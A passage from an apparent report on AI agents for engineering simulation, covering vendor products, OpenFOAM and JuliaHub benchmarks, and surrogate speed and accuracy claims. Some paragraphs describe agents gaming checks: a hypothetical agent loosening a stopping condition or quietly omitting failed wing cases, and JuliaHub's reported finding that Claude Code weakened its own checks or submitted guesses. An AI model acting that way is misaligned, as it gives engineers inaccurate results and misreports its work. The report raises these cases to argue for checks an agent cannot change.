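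Two weeks later, Luminary added an optional request identifier to Pipelines. If a program loses its connection and sends the same request again, the platform can recognise the repeat and avoid starting a second batch. Without the identifier, an unattended agent that retries its requests could pay for a thousand simulations twice.

In June 2026, Luminary Cloud (2026) extended the tool server to generate data at scale through Pipelines. An outside agent could then start large batches as well as write code for them. A customer could probably have put together a good part of an agent-led study without Autopilot, with the outside agent choosing the designs, filling in the table, starting the runs and analysing the results.

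Luminary Cloud's *Release Notes* (2026) for June 30 describe a visualisation agent that suggests useful views of a result and creates them from requests in ordinary language. These views include a slice through the air behind a wing or lines that follow the flow. Users can refer to surfaces by informal names and ask for several views in one message.

The same update let a company write default instructions for all its Luminary agents. For example, an administrator could tell them to repeat every close comparison on a finer mesh. The language model receives these instructions as text and may not follow them. OpenShell's rules are stricter because they work outside the language model and can block an action before it happens.

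In July 2026 the notebook still worked mainly as an assistant. It marked its proposed changes to the user's code in colour so the user could review them before accepting. It is unclear whether Autopilot uses any of these earlier parts.

### Sixty wing cases and six failed runs

An invented example shows how much the choice between a script, an optimiser, an assistant and an agent matters when something goes wrong. An engineer wants the lift and drag of a wing for every combination of five sweep angles (how far the wing leans back), four thicknesses and three angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), which makes 60 cases. Each case takes one hour on one machine with the usual averaged method, and the platform can run them all at once.

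The engineer starts the batch at 5 p.m. on a Friday. By 6 p.m., 54 of the 60 runs have converged. The table shows how many of the five sweep angles converged for each combination of thickness and angle of attack. Thickness is given as a percentage of the wing's length from front to back.

| Thickness | 2 degrees | 8 degrees | 14 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 percent | 4 | 5 | 5 |
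| 15 percent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 18 percent | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An expert would suspect two causes for the six failures. Five involve the thinnest wings at the steepest angle, where air has to turn sharply around a thin front edge and easily breaks away. The flow there is probably unsteady, so a solver that assumes steady flow can't converge. The sixth case, at 2 degrees, failed even though neighboring cases converged, which points to a bad cell in its mesh. Luminary's adaptive meshing refines the cells according to the flow, so the same wing can get a good mesh at one angle and a faulty one at another.

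A **script** ends with 54 results and six failed runs. If the engineer had set it to retry failed runs with more cautious solver settings, it would retry all six. This might fix the case at 2 degrees, but it would waste five machine hours on the others. Luminary's users have been able to cancel single runs in a batch since March 2026, so an engineer who was watching could stop those five.

An **optimiser** would probably not run all 60 cases. If it is set to find the lowest drag at 2 degrees, it only needs to consider the 20 wing shapes at that angle, and it may find the best one after trying half of them. But a failed run returns no drag, so the engineer has to decide beforehand what value to use instead. A common choice is a very high drag, say 1,000 counts. If the wing with the faulty mesh would have had the lowest drag, at 205 counts, the optimiser rejects the best design because of one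 bad cell. It may also avoid similar wings. And since it never tries 14 degrees, the engineer learns nothing about how the thin wings behave there.

With an **assistant**, nothing happens over the weekend. At nine on Monday, the engineer asks why the six runs failed. The assistant points out what five of them have in common, then proposes a new mesh for the sixth and a time-resolved method for the thin wings. The engineer checks and approves the proposal. If a time-resolved run takes 20 hours, the last results arrive at five on Tuesday morning.

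An agent could begin on Friday evening. A careful one would remesh the case at 2 degrees and test its explanation on one of the thin wings. At the same time, it would repeat one of the thicker wings with the time-resolved method, even though that case had already converged, because the final table would otherwise compare wings computed with two different methods. For example, the averaged method might give 640 counts of drag for the 12 percent wing at 14 degrees, while the time-resolved method gives 665 for the same wing and 900 for the thin one. The thin wing then has 235 counts more drag, and the other 25 counts of the apparent 260-count difference come from the change of method.

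These runs finish at 2 p.m. on Saturday. The agent then starts the runs for the other four thin wings, which finish at 10 a.m. on Sunday, so the engineer has the full table on Monday instead of Tuesday. The extra work takes one machine hour for the run on the new mesh, 100 for the five thin wings and 20 for the comparison. With the 60 hours originally planned, the study uses 181 machine hours, about three times the plan.

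Many companies would want someone to approve a bill that tripled. But if the agent has to ask on Friday evening, it gets no answer until Monday and loses its advantage over the assistant. Before leaving, the engineer could instead approve up to 150 extra machine hours. A limit set in advance controls spending without stopping the work, and it would be one of the first things to look for in Autopilot.

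Spending limits do not prevent bad choices, though. Suppose the drag of a thin wing keeps swinging between 800 and 1,000 counts. An agent could loosen the stopping condition until the run qualifies as converged, and the table would then show whatever value the solver had reached. It could also drop the six cases and report only the remaining 54. Neither takes much computing, so a rule that requires approval only for expensive steps would miss both. The engineer needs a record of every changed setting and every omitted case. Looking at the flow itself also helps, and Luminary has let users download flow data from failed simulations since June 2025.

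With a surrogate instead of a solver, the study would have no failed runs, and at one second per prediction the table would be full in a minute. But the failed runs were useful because they showed that the flow over the thin wings had changed. A surrogate trained only on steady flow would return a plausible drag for those wings too, with no warning. The surrogate could be used to pick the four most promising shapes, which the solver would then run at all three angles. That takes 12 solver runs instead of 60, but a good wing might never reach the solver if the surrogate's prediction for it is wrong.

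### Rescale, PhysicsX and Dyad

Rescale sells cloud computing for engineering simulation, and its agents take over work before and after the solver run. Rescale's *Spring Product Showcase 2026* (2026) lists their tasks as checking inputs, diagnosing failures, writing reports and setting up the next round. In the wing study, checking inputs could prevent the most wasted work, because a wrong reference area would spoil all 60 cases before anyone noticed. The agents would then help explain the six failures and prepare the new runs.

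Rescale promises human control "at every key decision point", but it is unclear which decisions count as key. They might include restarting a failed run, in which case the engineer in the example still loses the weekend, or only the choice of the final wing, in which case the agents can do nearly everything else alone. Rescale also offers a Simulation Guide Agent, which uses technical documents, templates and the team's practices to help users choose a workflow and configure jobs. Users can verify its recommendations before acting on them, so it is closer to an assistant. The company describes its agents as steps toward engineering processes that agents handle from end to end.

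PhysicsX is developing an agent with a wider range of tasks, working with the team behind Microsoft's Surface laptops to study how heat moves through the devices. According to NVIDIA, the agent first tests how much the answer depends on the mesh. It then generates simulations, trains a surrogate on them and uses the surrogate to search for better designs.

During the search, the PhysicsX agent keeps monitoring the surrogate's accuracy. This matters because an optimiser can favour designs that look good only because the surrogate is wrong about them. If two laptop designs both reach 80 degrees, but the surrogate predicts 76 for one and 84 for the other, the search will favour the first. Designs that the surrogate overrates therefore accumulate among the best candidates. Running a solver on each finalist would expose these errors. NVIDIA says the agent compresses weeks of manual work, but it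 is unclear which steps an engineer has to approve.

JuliaHub's Dyad agent writes the physical model, which is an earlier and quite different task. Luminary's solver already contains the equations for airflow, but Dyad is meant for systems of connected parts, such as the compressor, pipes and heat exchangers of a chiller, where someone first has to write down how each part behaves. These models usually don't need a mesh, because they describe each part with a few quantities instead of a field.

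JuliaHub's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?* (2026) describes the agent's steps in a test. The agent reads the problem, derives the physics, writes the model, compiles it into a runnable program, simulates it and verifies the result. The procedure includes no human approval. Afterwards, a separate grading program simulates the agent's model and a hidden correct one and compares how their results change over time.

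An engineer on a real project has no hidden correct model to compare with. If the agent forgets that heat leaks into a cold pipe, the chiller model may still compile and run, but its temperatures will be wrong. A failed run exposed the mistake with the thin wings, but there may be no failed run here. The best time for an engineer to catch the mistake is before the simulation, by reading the equations, but it is unclear whether Dyad pauses for approval at that point in everyday use.

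## How well AI agents carry out simulation work in tests

An agent can succeed at a simulation in four senses, and a published success rate often refers to only one. The run may finish without an error, its numbers may match a reference such as a trusted simulation or a measurement, its physical assumptions may be right for the case, and the result may answer the engineer's question.

A run can finish and still rest on a wrong assumption. In a closed box of air ten centimetres across, with the left wall ten degrees warmer than the right, the air beside the warm wall gets lighter and rises while the air beside the cold wall sinks. This circulation carries about nine times as much heat across the box as still air would. If an agent picks a solver that treats the air's density as constant, nothing pushes the simulated air upwards, so it stays still. The run finishes, the residual falls quickly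 because the problem is easier, and the temperature changes smoothly from one wall to the other, but the predicted heat flow is only about a ninth of the real one.

Comparing the result with a reference reveals the mistake only if the comparison uses the right quantity. In both simulations the temperature at the centre of the box is halfway between those of the walls, so checking only that value would miss the mistake. Even a correct simulation may not help the engineer. If the box holds a circuit board and the engineer wants to know whether it will overheat, the heat from the board may matter more than the temperature difference between the walls.

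### Tests with OpenFOAM

Most academic tests of simulation agents use OpenFOAM, a free collection of flow solvers. It suits language models because users set up a case in text files and start it with typed commands. In a typical test, the agent gets a plain-language description of the case, writes the files, builds the mesh and runs the solver.

*CFDLLMBench* (2025) includes a set of such cases called FoamBench. The best success rates, 34 percent on the basic cases and 25 percent on the advanced ones, came from Claude Sonnet 3.5 working inside Foam-Agent, a harness that looks up relevant documents and reviews failed attempts. On a separate set of programming problems in fluid dynamics, the best success rate was about 14 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do, but they are still useful for comparing how many runs finish with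 how many pass a stricter test.

*Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) collects results for several agents, including ChatCFD, which combines a knowledge base with a step that locates errors. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) covers FlamePilot, an agent for simulating flames.

| Agent | Cases | Runs that finished | Result of a stricter test |
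|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent | 110 basic FoamBench cases | 88.2% | 34% success |
| Foam-Agent | 16 advanced FoamBench cases | 62.5% | 25% success |
| FlamePilot | The same 16 advanced cases | More than 62.5% | 43.8% success |
| ChatCFD | 315 tutorial, wiki and altered cases | 82.1% | 68.1% physical fidelity |

The two Foam-Agent columns may come from different versions of the agent, and the studies define their stricter tests differently. ChatCFD's physical fidelity, for example, combines checks of the operating conditions, the physical models and the features of the flow. Still, the stricter test gives a lower figure in every row. Foam-Agent got ten of the 16 advanced cases to run, while the best success rate at the time was four of 16. FlamePilot raised that to seven, an improvement of only three cases.

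Basic cases may also overstate an agent's ability. Many resemble OpenFOAM's tutorials, which are public and probably in the training data of most language models. FlamePilot could consult a folder of these tutorials during the test. An agent can do well on such cases by finding the nearest example and changing a few numbers, but this method helps much less with a new product.

In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise existing tests for relying on tutorial-level cases and rewarding runs that merely finish. Their own benchmark varies the workflow in five ways and scores separately whether the run finished, whether the numerical method was sound, and whether the quantity the engineer wanted met its criteria. In their tests, many simulations that finished failed the numerical criteria or gave an unacceptable value for that quantity.

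Agents most easily correct errors that the solver reports. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that OpenFOAM's detailed error messages let agents locate a fault and make a small repair, often without human help. Agents had more trouble with errors that produce no message, such as a mesh that leaves out an obstacle. If an agent leaves a building out of a simulation of wind in a street, the solver calculates air flowing through the space where the building should be and reports no error.

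*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests agents on scientific software, with 14 tasks in OpenFOAM. One is a heated square cavity like the box of air above, and others include flow around a cylinder and turbulent flow over a bump. The agent has to deliver a converged solution on both a coarse and a fine mesh, and each run must pass four checks. Three of the failures came from a mistake with nested quotation marks, which stopped the agent's code before it typed anything, and another came from a file that the agent closed before writing to it. An agent with its own tools for setting up a case would be less likely to fail in these ways.

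A low score can also result from flaws in the benchmark. A case-by-case check of FlamePilot's work found that some of its meshes for complicated shapes were better than the reference meshes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a broader audit of six benchmarks of physics problems, in which experts attributed 63 percent of the error cases they audited to errors in the benchmarks themselves. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 percent of the problems in each benchmark in at least one of four attempts. That measure is generous, because a model with a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt would score about 94 percent. The problems also had definite answers and complete descriptions, whereas an engineer's request often leaves out an important assumption.

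### JuliaHub's three studies

JuliaHub's three 2026 studies all included the agent from Dyad, a modelling tool that JuliaHub sells. The test problems involve systems of equations rather than flow around a meshed shape, but they are relevant to simulation agents in general because JuliaHub chose problems where a wrong model can compile and run without errors.

The July study kept Dyad's harness fixed and changed the language model. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives harder problems more weight, JuliaHub reports 0.889 for Claude Fable 5, 0.814 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.786 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.727 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model had three trials on each of four problems and one on a fifth, a simulation of NASA's HL-20 flight vehicle. Thirteen runs per model are too few to be sure of the order of models with similar scores. Fable cost $9.60 per trial, compared with $1.74 for Sol.

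JuliaHub's *The Best AI Models Fail at Physics* (2026) reports a September comparison of Dyad's agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 but ran it in different harnesses. A trial passed if the average error of the agent's simulation model against the hidden reference stayed below a fixed limit. Dyad scored 0.899 and Claude Code 0.533. Dyad cost $4.20 and took 18 minutes per trial, compared with $4.65 and 20 minutes for Claude Code.

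JuliaHub is inconsistent about the number of trials. It describes twelve per problem for each harness, or 96 in total, but it also reports that Dyad passed 11 of 12 trials and Claude Code 7 of 12. The scores for individual problems fit three trials each:

| Problem | What the agent has to get right | Dyad | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive consistency | Avoid assuming constant properties, which would break a conservation law | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
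| Steady-state linearization | Repair a broken model, find its steady states and derive a simpler model | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Constrained consistency | Derive the law for density, with the usual shortcut forbidden | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Relativistic dynamics | Start a charged particle in a state that relativity allows | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Randomly shuffling the six results on each of the two harder problems between the harnesses would put Dyad this far ahead only 4 percent of the time. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain, since one more pass for Claude Code on the relativistic problem would have raised its score by about 0.10.

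That problem shows how a small slip can go unnoticed. Relativity ties a particle's energy $E$ to its momentum $p$ and mass $m$:

$$E^2=(pc)^2+(mc^2)^2$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Suppose the particle starts with a momentum of $2mc$. An agent that adds the everyday formula for kinetic energy, $p^2/2m$, to the energy at rest gets $3mc^2$, but the correct total is about $2.24mc^2$. The simulation would run from either value, though with the larger one it would follow a particle that cannot exist.

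JuliaHub recorded every step of the runs and looked for patterns in how the agents checked their work. When Claude Code failed one of its own checks, it tended to weaken the check or submit a guess. The same language model did the physics correctly when it had to satisfy a physical law that it could not edit. The failures JuliaHub describes in detail had average errors of 21 and 64 percent, while the passes were within 0.1 percent. An agent would be weakening a check in a similar way if it loosened a stopping condition until a wing simulation counted as converged.

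In the third study, Chris Rackauckas and Venkateshprasad Bhat tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They compared how well each model solved engineering problems on its own and inside Dyad, and concluded that these models can do this work only with a specialised harness. Chokshi (2026), in *November 2026 Newsletter*, calls the gap "hard to miss" but gives no scores. The result would matter to defence companies with air-gapped computers, since they often cannot use the leading closed models.

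JuliaHub has an interest in the outcome of all these comparisons. It argues that it has an incentive to test language models honestly, because Dyad works with models from several vendors and customers benefit from knowing which is best. This argument is reasonable for the July study but does not apply to the September study, in which JuliaHub's own product was one of the two tested.

JuliaHub sealed its problems, so the agents could neither see nor change the reference or the grading program. This prevents an agent from passing by editing the test, and the mechanical comparison rules out a lenient judge. But JuliaHub still chose the problems, the weights and the tolerance, and a sealed reference can still be wrong. The problems also come from the company's internal tests, so its developers may have improved Dyad on these same tasks, even though the agent never saw the answers. Both agents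 probably had to use Dyad's own modelling language, in which case the test does not show how Claude Code would have done with tools its users might choose themselves.

### Tests of wider engineering work

On November 3, 2026, OpenAI published *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, an account of engineering work with its models that covers mechanical and electrical design as well as simulation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives scores on BenchCAD 2.0, which tests whether models can rebuild three-dimensional parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board. An unreleased internal model averaged 0.875, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting averaged 0.594. It is unclear how the test awards partial credit.

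This is a large improvement in an ability that simulation agents need, since a study starts with a CAD model. However, the scores do not measure how well a model runs simulations. An AI model could rebuild a wing perfectly and then choose a turbulence model that is wrong near stall.

OpenAI also used Astra to design a small device through which people can talk to Codex, its coding agent. Two employees finished the design in less than a week as a side project, without directly editing Astra's work, and a contract manufacturer built a small batch of prototypes within a month. The device would still need several rounds of review and changes before mass production. Astra did not always account for tolerances, the manufacturer's capabilities, or the details that workers need during assembly. The project shows that an agent can help take a design to the prototype stage, but OpenAI describes only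 this one project, so the success rate is unknown.

Google researchers have published a larger test with detailed grading. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) assembled 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering, such as sizing cables or choosing a cooling tower. For each task, the agent gets a project folder with about 61 files on average, some outdated or irrelevant, and has to produce reports, calculations or drawings. Few of the tasks resemble a flow simulation, but the folders reflect how engineers receive information at work.

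Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had the highest overall score, 50.6 percent, and scored 46.6 percent on structural engineering alone. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scored 48.3 percent overall at about half the cost. The researchers made about half of the tasks harder until an agent running Claude Opus 5 stopped doing well on them, so these scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary engineering work.

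Expert engineers wrote 44 of the tasks, and a language model marks the answers against a list of specific requirements. For most of the other tasks, which engineers and agents created together, Han and colleagues use the formula

$$s=0.4\,p+0.6\,G\,O'$$

Here $p$ is the share of all constraints that the design meets. $G$ is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint (the ones on safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. $O'$ measures how good the design is, for example how much cheaper it is than a simple but acceptable one. A design that meets 91 percent of the constraints but breaks one hard constraint scores 0.36, however cheap it is.

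Opus 5.5 in Claude Code met 91 percent of the constraints on average, but only 41.3 percent of the items it delivered met every hard constraint. If a design has nine requirements and the agent has a 91 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all nine only 43 percent of the time. A simulation study similarly requires the shape, mesh, physics, boundary conditions and reference values to all be right.

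### The harness or the language model

JuliaHub concludes from its studies that the harness matters more than the model in physical modelling, mainly because changing the harness shifted the score by 0.366, while changing among four models shifted it by only 0.162. Han and colleagues conclude the opposite. They ran 14 models, most of them in all seven harnesses. Results varied by about 50 percentage points between models, while a single model's results varied by 0.7 to 12.1 points between harnesses, with a median of 3.0.

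Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. JuliaHub compared four strong models, three of them from the same OpenAI family. Google's test included much weaker ones, four of which scored below 7 percent. The five best models in Google's test scored between 42.6 and 50.6 percent. For a company that would only consider the leading models, this 8-point spread is more relevant than the spread across all the models tested.

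The choice of harnesses matters even more, because all seven in Google's test are general-purpose tools for coding and office work, and none has a compiler or checks designed for physical modelling. Such similar tools can be expected to give similar results. Dyad is built for physical modelling, so Google's result does not contradict JuliaHub's claim about specialised harnesses. It does suggest that switching from one general agent to another will do little to improve scores. Switching can still change the cost, since Opus 5.5 cost $35.15 per task in Codex and $17.18 in Claude Code for nearly the same score.

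The tasks differ too. Much of Google's test is finding the right document and reconciling conflicting ones, which a physics tool would not help much with. JuliaHub's harder problems have an exact law that the answer must obey, and a harness can enforce it. Even so, Dyad had an advantage on only two of the four problems. On the steady-state problem, both agents passed every trial, and Claude Code cost less and was faster.

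Research on OpenFOAM agents offers some support for specialised harnesses. Yin and colleagues designed their agent to diagnose failures from the simulation's output and turn what it learns into reusable instructions, keeping only those that help in paired comparisons. It achieved substantially higher acceptance rates than other agents. FlamePilot improved on Foam-Agent, but a newer language model may account for some of the improvement.

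Stronger models may make some of these aids unnecessary. In Google's test, switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 raised the best score by 8 points, more than any change of harness did for Opus 5.5. JuliaHub ran its September comparison on the older Opus 4.8, and by November its agent used Opus 5.5 by default, so the gap between Dyad and Claude Code may already be different. JuliaHub's *Why the Agent Harness Matters For Physical AI* (2026) partly tests this by running two models in both harnesses. It would be more convincing if an outside group ran several weak and strong models in both kinds of harness, using its own problems.

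So far, the evidence favours a specialised harness for tasks where mistakes cause no visible error and the harness can check the answer against something the agent did not write. The evidence gives no reason to expect a harness to make up for a weak language model on the rest of an engineer's work.

### What the tests imply for Autopilot

Nobody appears to have published a test of Autopilot, and none of the benchmarks above includes it. The benchmarks also do not let an agent choose between a solver and a surrogate model, so they do not test whether an agent would notice when the surrogate's error is too large.

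Autopilot should complete a larger share of its runs than the OpenFOAM agents if it uses Luminary's own solver and automatic meshing, because it wouldn't have to write dozens of configuration files from scratch. But a simulation with a missing obstacle or a wrong reference area would still run without errors, so a high completion rate would be weak evidence that Autopilot's results are right.

Luminary could reduce the risk with checks that the agent cannot change. For instance, a separate program could compare the reference area with the CAD model, confirm that as much air leaves the simulated region as enters it, and require a second mesh before the agent reports a small difference in drag. The customer could set the limits for these checks. The checks would not catch every wrong assumption. In the box of air, mass is conserved because nothing moves, so an engineer or a further check would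 have to determine whether warm air should rise.

Customers would also learn little from a demonstration of a single study, because an agent's results can vary between runs. In Google's test, the best and worst scores from three runs of the same agent on the same task differed by 15.4 points on average. Customers would need to repeat their tests whenever Luminary changes the language model behind Autopilot.

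A customer could build such a test from finished studies whose answers the agent cannot see. The set should include some deliberate faults, such as a half-wing assigned the whole wing's area. Engineers should give separate scores for finding the faults and for finishing the runs. The set needs to be fairly large, because an agent that gets one study in ten wrong has a 35 percent chance of passing ten in a row and a 4 percent chance of passing thirty.

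## How far the claims of speed and accuracy can be trusted

It is unclear how fast or how accurate Autopilot and the Continual models are. Luminary's published figures concern its solver, its SHIFT models and individual customers, and they compare different things. In his interview with Aerospace America, Alonso compared a surrogate that answers in less than a second with simulations that take hours. AIAA's notice for his talk *Harnessing Physics AI Models to Accelerate Aerospace Concept Exploration and Design* gives one to three seconds.

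Luminary's own solver, however, no longer needs hours for many cases. According to NVIDIA, it computed the airflow around a complete aircraft at take-off, on 150 million cells, in about seven minutes with 40 GPUs. The same calculation would have taken six to eight hours on 2,000 to 3,000 CPU cores. A one-second prediction is about 25,000 times faster than the CPU calculation, but only 420 times faster than the solver that Luminary sells alongside the surrogate. If the comparison also counts the number of GPUs, a surrogate that needs one GPU for one second uses 1/16,800 of the GPU time that the solver used.

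The 336-fold figure that Luminary Cloud advertises for Piper Aircraft involves no surrogate. NVIDIA's best-known figure, a 500-fold speedup, also relies on a solver. Costa, in *NVIDIA AI Physics Transforms Aerospace and Automotive Design, Accelerating Engineering by 500x*, attributes it to two gains multiplied together. Running a fluid solver on GPUs makes it up to 50 times faster, and starting it from a neural network's good first guess adds a factor of ten.

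| Claim | Slower side | Faster side | Does a network replace the solver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminary's surrogates, "less than a second" | A simulation that takes hours | One prediction | Yes |
| Luminary's solver on a full aircraft | 2,000–3,000 cores for 6–8 hours | 40 GPUs for 7 minutes | No |
| Piper Aircraft, 336-fold | 7 days of mesh preparation | Half an hour of set-up and solving | No |
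| NVIDIA, 500-fold | A solver run by "traditional methods" | A solver on GPUs with a network's first guess | No |

NVIDIA (2026) has since advertised simulation 15,000 times faster for the electronics maker Wistron, but the basis of that comparison is unclear.

### How many predictions pay for a model

Alonso's comparison leaves out the computing needed to make the surrogate. If a model learns from 1,000 two-hour simulations and then trains for 200 hours on the same kind of machine, making it takes 2,200 hours of computing, as much as 1,100 solver runs. The model saves computing only after engineers have used it in place of more than 1,100 runs.

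Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, give the general formula for this break-even point:

$$N^*=\frac{N_{\text{train}}\,c_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{solver}}-c_{\text{model}}}$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training simulations, $c_{\text{data}}$ the cost of each, and $C_{\text{train}}$ the cost of training. The denominator is the saving per use, which is the cost of a solver run minus the cost of a prediction. In the example, a prediction that takes one second gives a break-even of 1,100 uses. If it took twelve minutes, only ten times faster than the solver, the break-even would rise to 1,222. Once predictions are much faster than the solver, speeding them up further barely lowers the break-even.

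The wing study in the first section needed 1,500 runs. At two hours each, the solver would take 3,000 hours, while the surrogate would take 2,200 hours plus 25 minutes for the predictions. Each prediction is 7,200 times faster than a solver run, but the whole study would use only about a quarter less computing.

With a faster solver, the surrogate has to replace more runs to break even. If each run took seven minutes instead of two hours and training still took 200 hours, it would have to replace about 2,700 runs. Luminary promotes its solver as a faster way to produce training data, but that speed also makes the surrogate less necessary.

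Huang and colleagues recalculated the speedup in a well-known case, the original application of the Fourier neural operator, an early network for solving physical equations. The network predicted a flow in 0.005 seconds, while the solver needed 2.2 seconds, a 440-fold speedup. The application required 30,000 predictions, which would have taken the solver a little over 18 hours. The network took about 12 hours, almost all of it spent generating data and training, so the overall speedup was about 1.5-fold.

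In their own experiment, on the seepage of fluid through porous material, the same type of network broke even only after more than 30,000 predictions when its error was below 1 percent. On a finer grid, the figure rose to about 900,000. The solver could match the network's accuracy on a coarse grid, while the network had to process the fine one. These two-dimensional problems are so quick to solve that the solver could run a very large number of them in the few hours it takes to train the network. For a car simulation that runs overnight on a cluster, training is a small part of the total computing time, and the break-even point is much closer to the number of training simulations.

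A company also saves time, not just computing. It can run the training simulations in parallel before a project starts, or reuse archived ones it has already paid for. A designer who gets a drag estimate during a meeting may make a better decision than one who gets it the next morning, even if both estimates take the same total computing.

The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it consists of waiting for the solver. If solving takes a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $S$ times faster, the project speeds up by

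$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/S}$$

If solving takes 40 percent of a ten-week project, removing it entirely leaves six weeks and makes the project 1.67 times faster. Even a surrogate only ten times faster than the solver would make the project 1.56 times faster. Autopilot is supposed to shorten the other six weeks, which go on shapes, meshes, checks and meetings. If it halved them and solving took no time, the project would take three weeks and be 3.3 times faster. If engineers then needed a week to check the agent's work, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

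The same arithmetic applies to claims about whole projects. Luminary Cloud's *Physics AI Accelerates Aircraft Design Time* reports that the aircraft developer Rune Aero cut its early development costs by 80 percent. If so, the work that Luminary's tools replaced must have made up at least 80 percent of those costs. That is possible in early design, when a small team does little besides compare shapes, but the same saving doesn't carry over to the cost of developing a complete aircraft.

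### Weak baselines

A speedup also depends on the solver chosen for comparison. The best-known criticism on this point changed how researchers read such claims. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for articles up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. They found 76 that claimed that machine learning was faster, and judged that 60 of these (79 percent) had used a weak baseline.

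A fair comparison between a surrogate and a solver has to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a solver also gets faster when the user accepts a coarser answer. The solver must be an efficient one for that problem, too. For example, if the same solver on a coarser mesh reached the surrogate's accuracy in 15 minutes, the surrogate would have to replace 8,800 coarse runs, rather than 1,100 fine ones, to recover the 2,200 hours it took to make.

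McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the solver beat the network in seven. One network that its developers had found to be 24 times faster than the solver was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. Another was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of a thousand. They also examined a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only successes and none mentioned only failures, which suggests that many unsuccessful attempts are never published.

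The 79 percent figure cannot simply be applied to Physics AI products. The review left out simulations that average out turbulence and those that compute only its large eddies, which are the usual kinds in industry. Most of the ten repeated comparisons concerned one- or two-dimensional problems in simple regions, where a specialised method can be extremely fast. A solver for a complete car probably has less room for such gains. But the rule about equal accuracy also applies to cars, and Alonso's comparison of seconds with hours doesn't meet it.

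McGreivy and Hakim's findings drew little rebuttal. Brandstetter (2024), in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, called the machine-learning approach promising, accepted that fair comparison had been a problem, and asked for stronger benchmarks. Brandstetter, who now leads Mistral's engineering work, had a stake because one of the seven results that McGreivy and Hakim overturned came from one of his papers.

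A later audit found the same problem in the design of solid parts. Topology optimisation decides where to put material so that a part is as stiff as possible for the amount used. In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) reran a network called Optimize Any Topology, whose published timings implied a 134-fold speedup over the conventional program. When they ran both original programs on one workstation, the speedup was 79-fold. Against an efficient GPU version of the same conventional algorithm, it was 19-fold. They then stopped the conventional program as soon as its design was as stiff as the network's, and the speedup fell to 3.5-fold. They chose that stopping point after seeing the runs, so 3.5 is the best case for the conventional program.

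A second closely studied method was slower than conventional code on all six two-dimensional test problems when the two were compared on equally stiff designs. Of six other methods, two kept their advantage, one kept part of it, one lost it, and two could not be compared.

### Why a small error can put two designs in the wrong order

Alonso told Tegler that the SHIFT models are accurate to within 1 percent, depending on the data, and the AIAA notice gives 1 to 2 percent for models trained in a specific domain. These figures are plausible, since *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (Emmi AI, 2025) reports an average drag error below 1 percent for Emmi AI's own network on Luminary's SUV simulations.

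An engineer choosing between two designs needs to know whether the predictions rank them correctly. Suppose design A has 1 percent less drag than design B, and each prediction has a standard error of 2 percent. If the two errors are independent, the predicted difference has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8 percent. The true difference is only about a third of that, so an engineer relying on the surrogate would choose the wrong design 36 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

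Similar designs often have similar errors, however, and the part they share cancels out in the comparison. With a true difference $d$, a standard error $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two errors, the chance of a wrong order is

$$P=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. For a standard error of 2 percent, this gives:

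| True difference in drag | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 36% | 31% | 13% |
| 2 percent | 24% | 16% | 1.3% |
| 5 percent | 3.9% | 0.6% | Almost never |

An accuracy of 2 percent is therefore good enough to tell apart designs that differ by 5 percent. Whether it is good enough for differences of 1 percent depends on the correlation, which vendors rarely publish. They could easily measure it by taking pairs of similar designs from the test set and counting how often the surrogate and the solver rank the same design as better.

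### Shapes unlike those in the training data

All the figures so far assume that a new design resembles the training designs. Turner, of Sandia, told Tegler that the real test comes with designs that don't. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), at Siemens and Stanford University, have since run such a test on cars. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, they used five networks trained on the saloon cars of DrivAerML to predict the surface pressure on vehicles from four other datasets, including the public sample of Luminary's SUV simulations.

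| Network | Error on saloon cars | Error on SUVs without new training | After fine-tuning on 10 SUVs | Trained from scratch on the same 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transolver | 4.2% | 73.3% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| GeoTransolver | 3.7% | 84.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| DoMINO | 18.6% | 68.7% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
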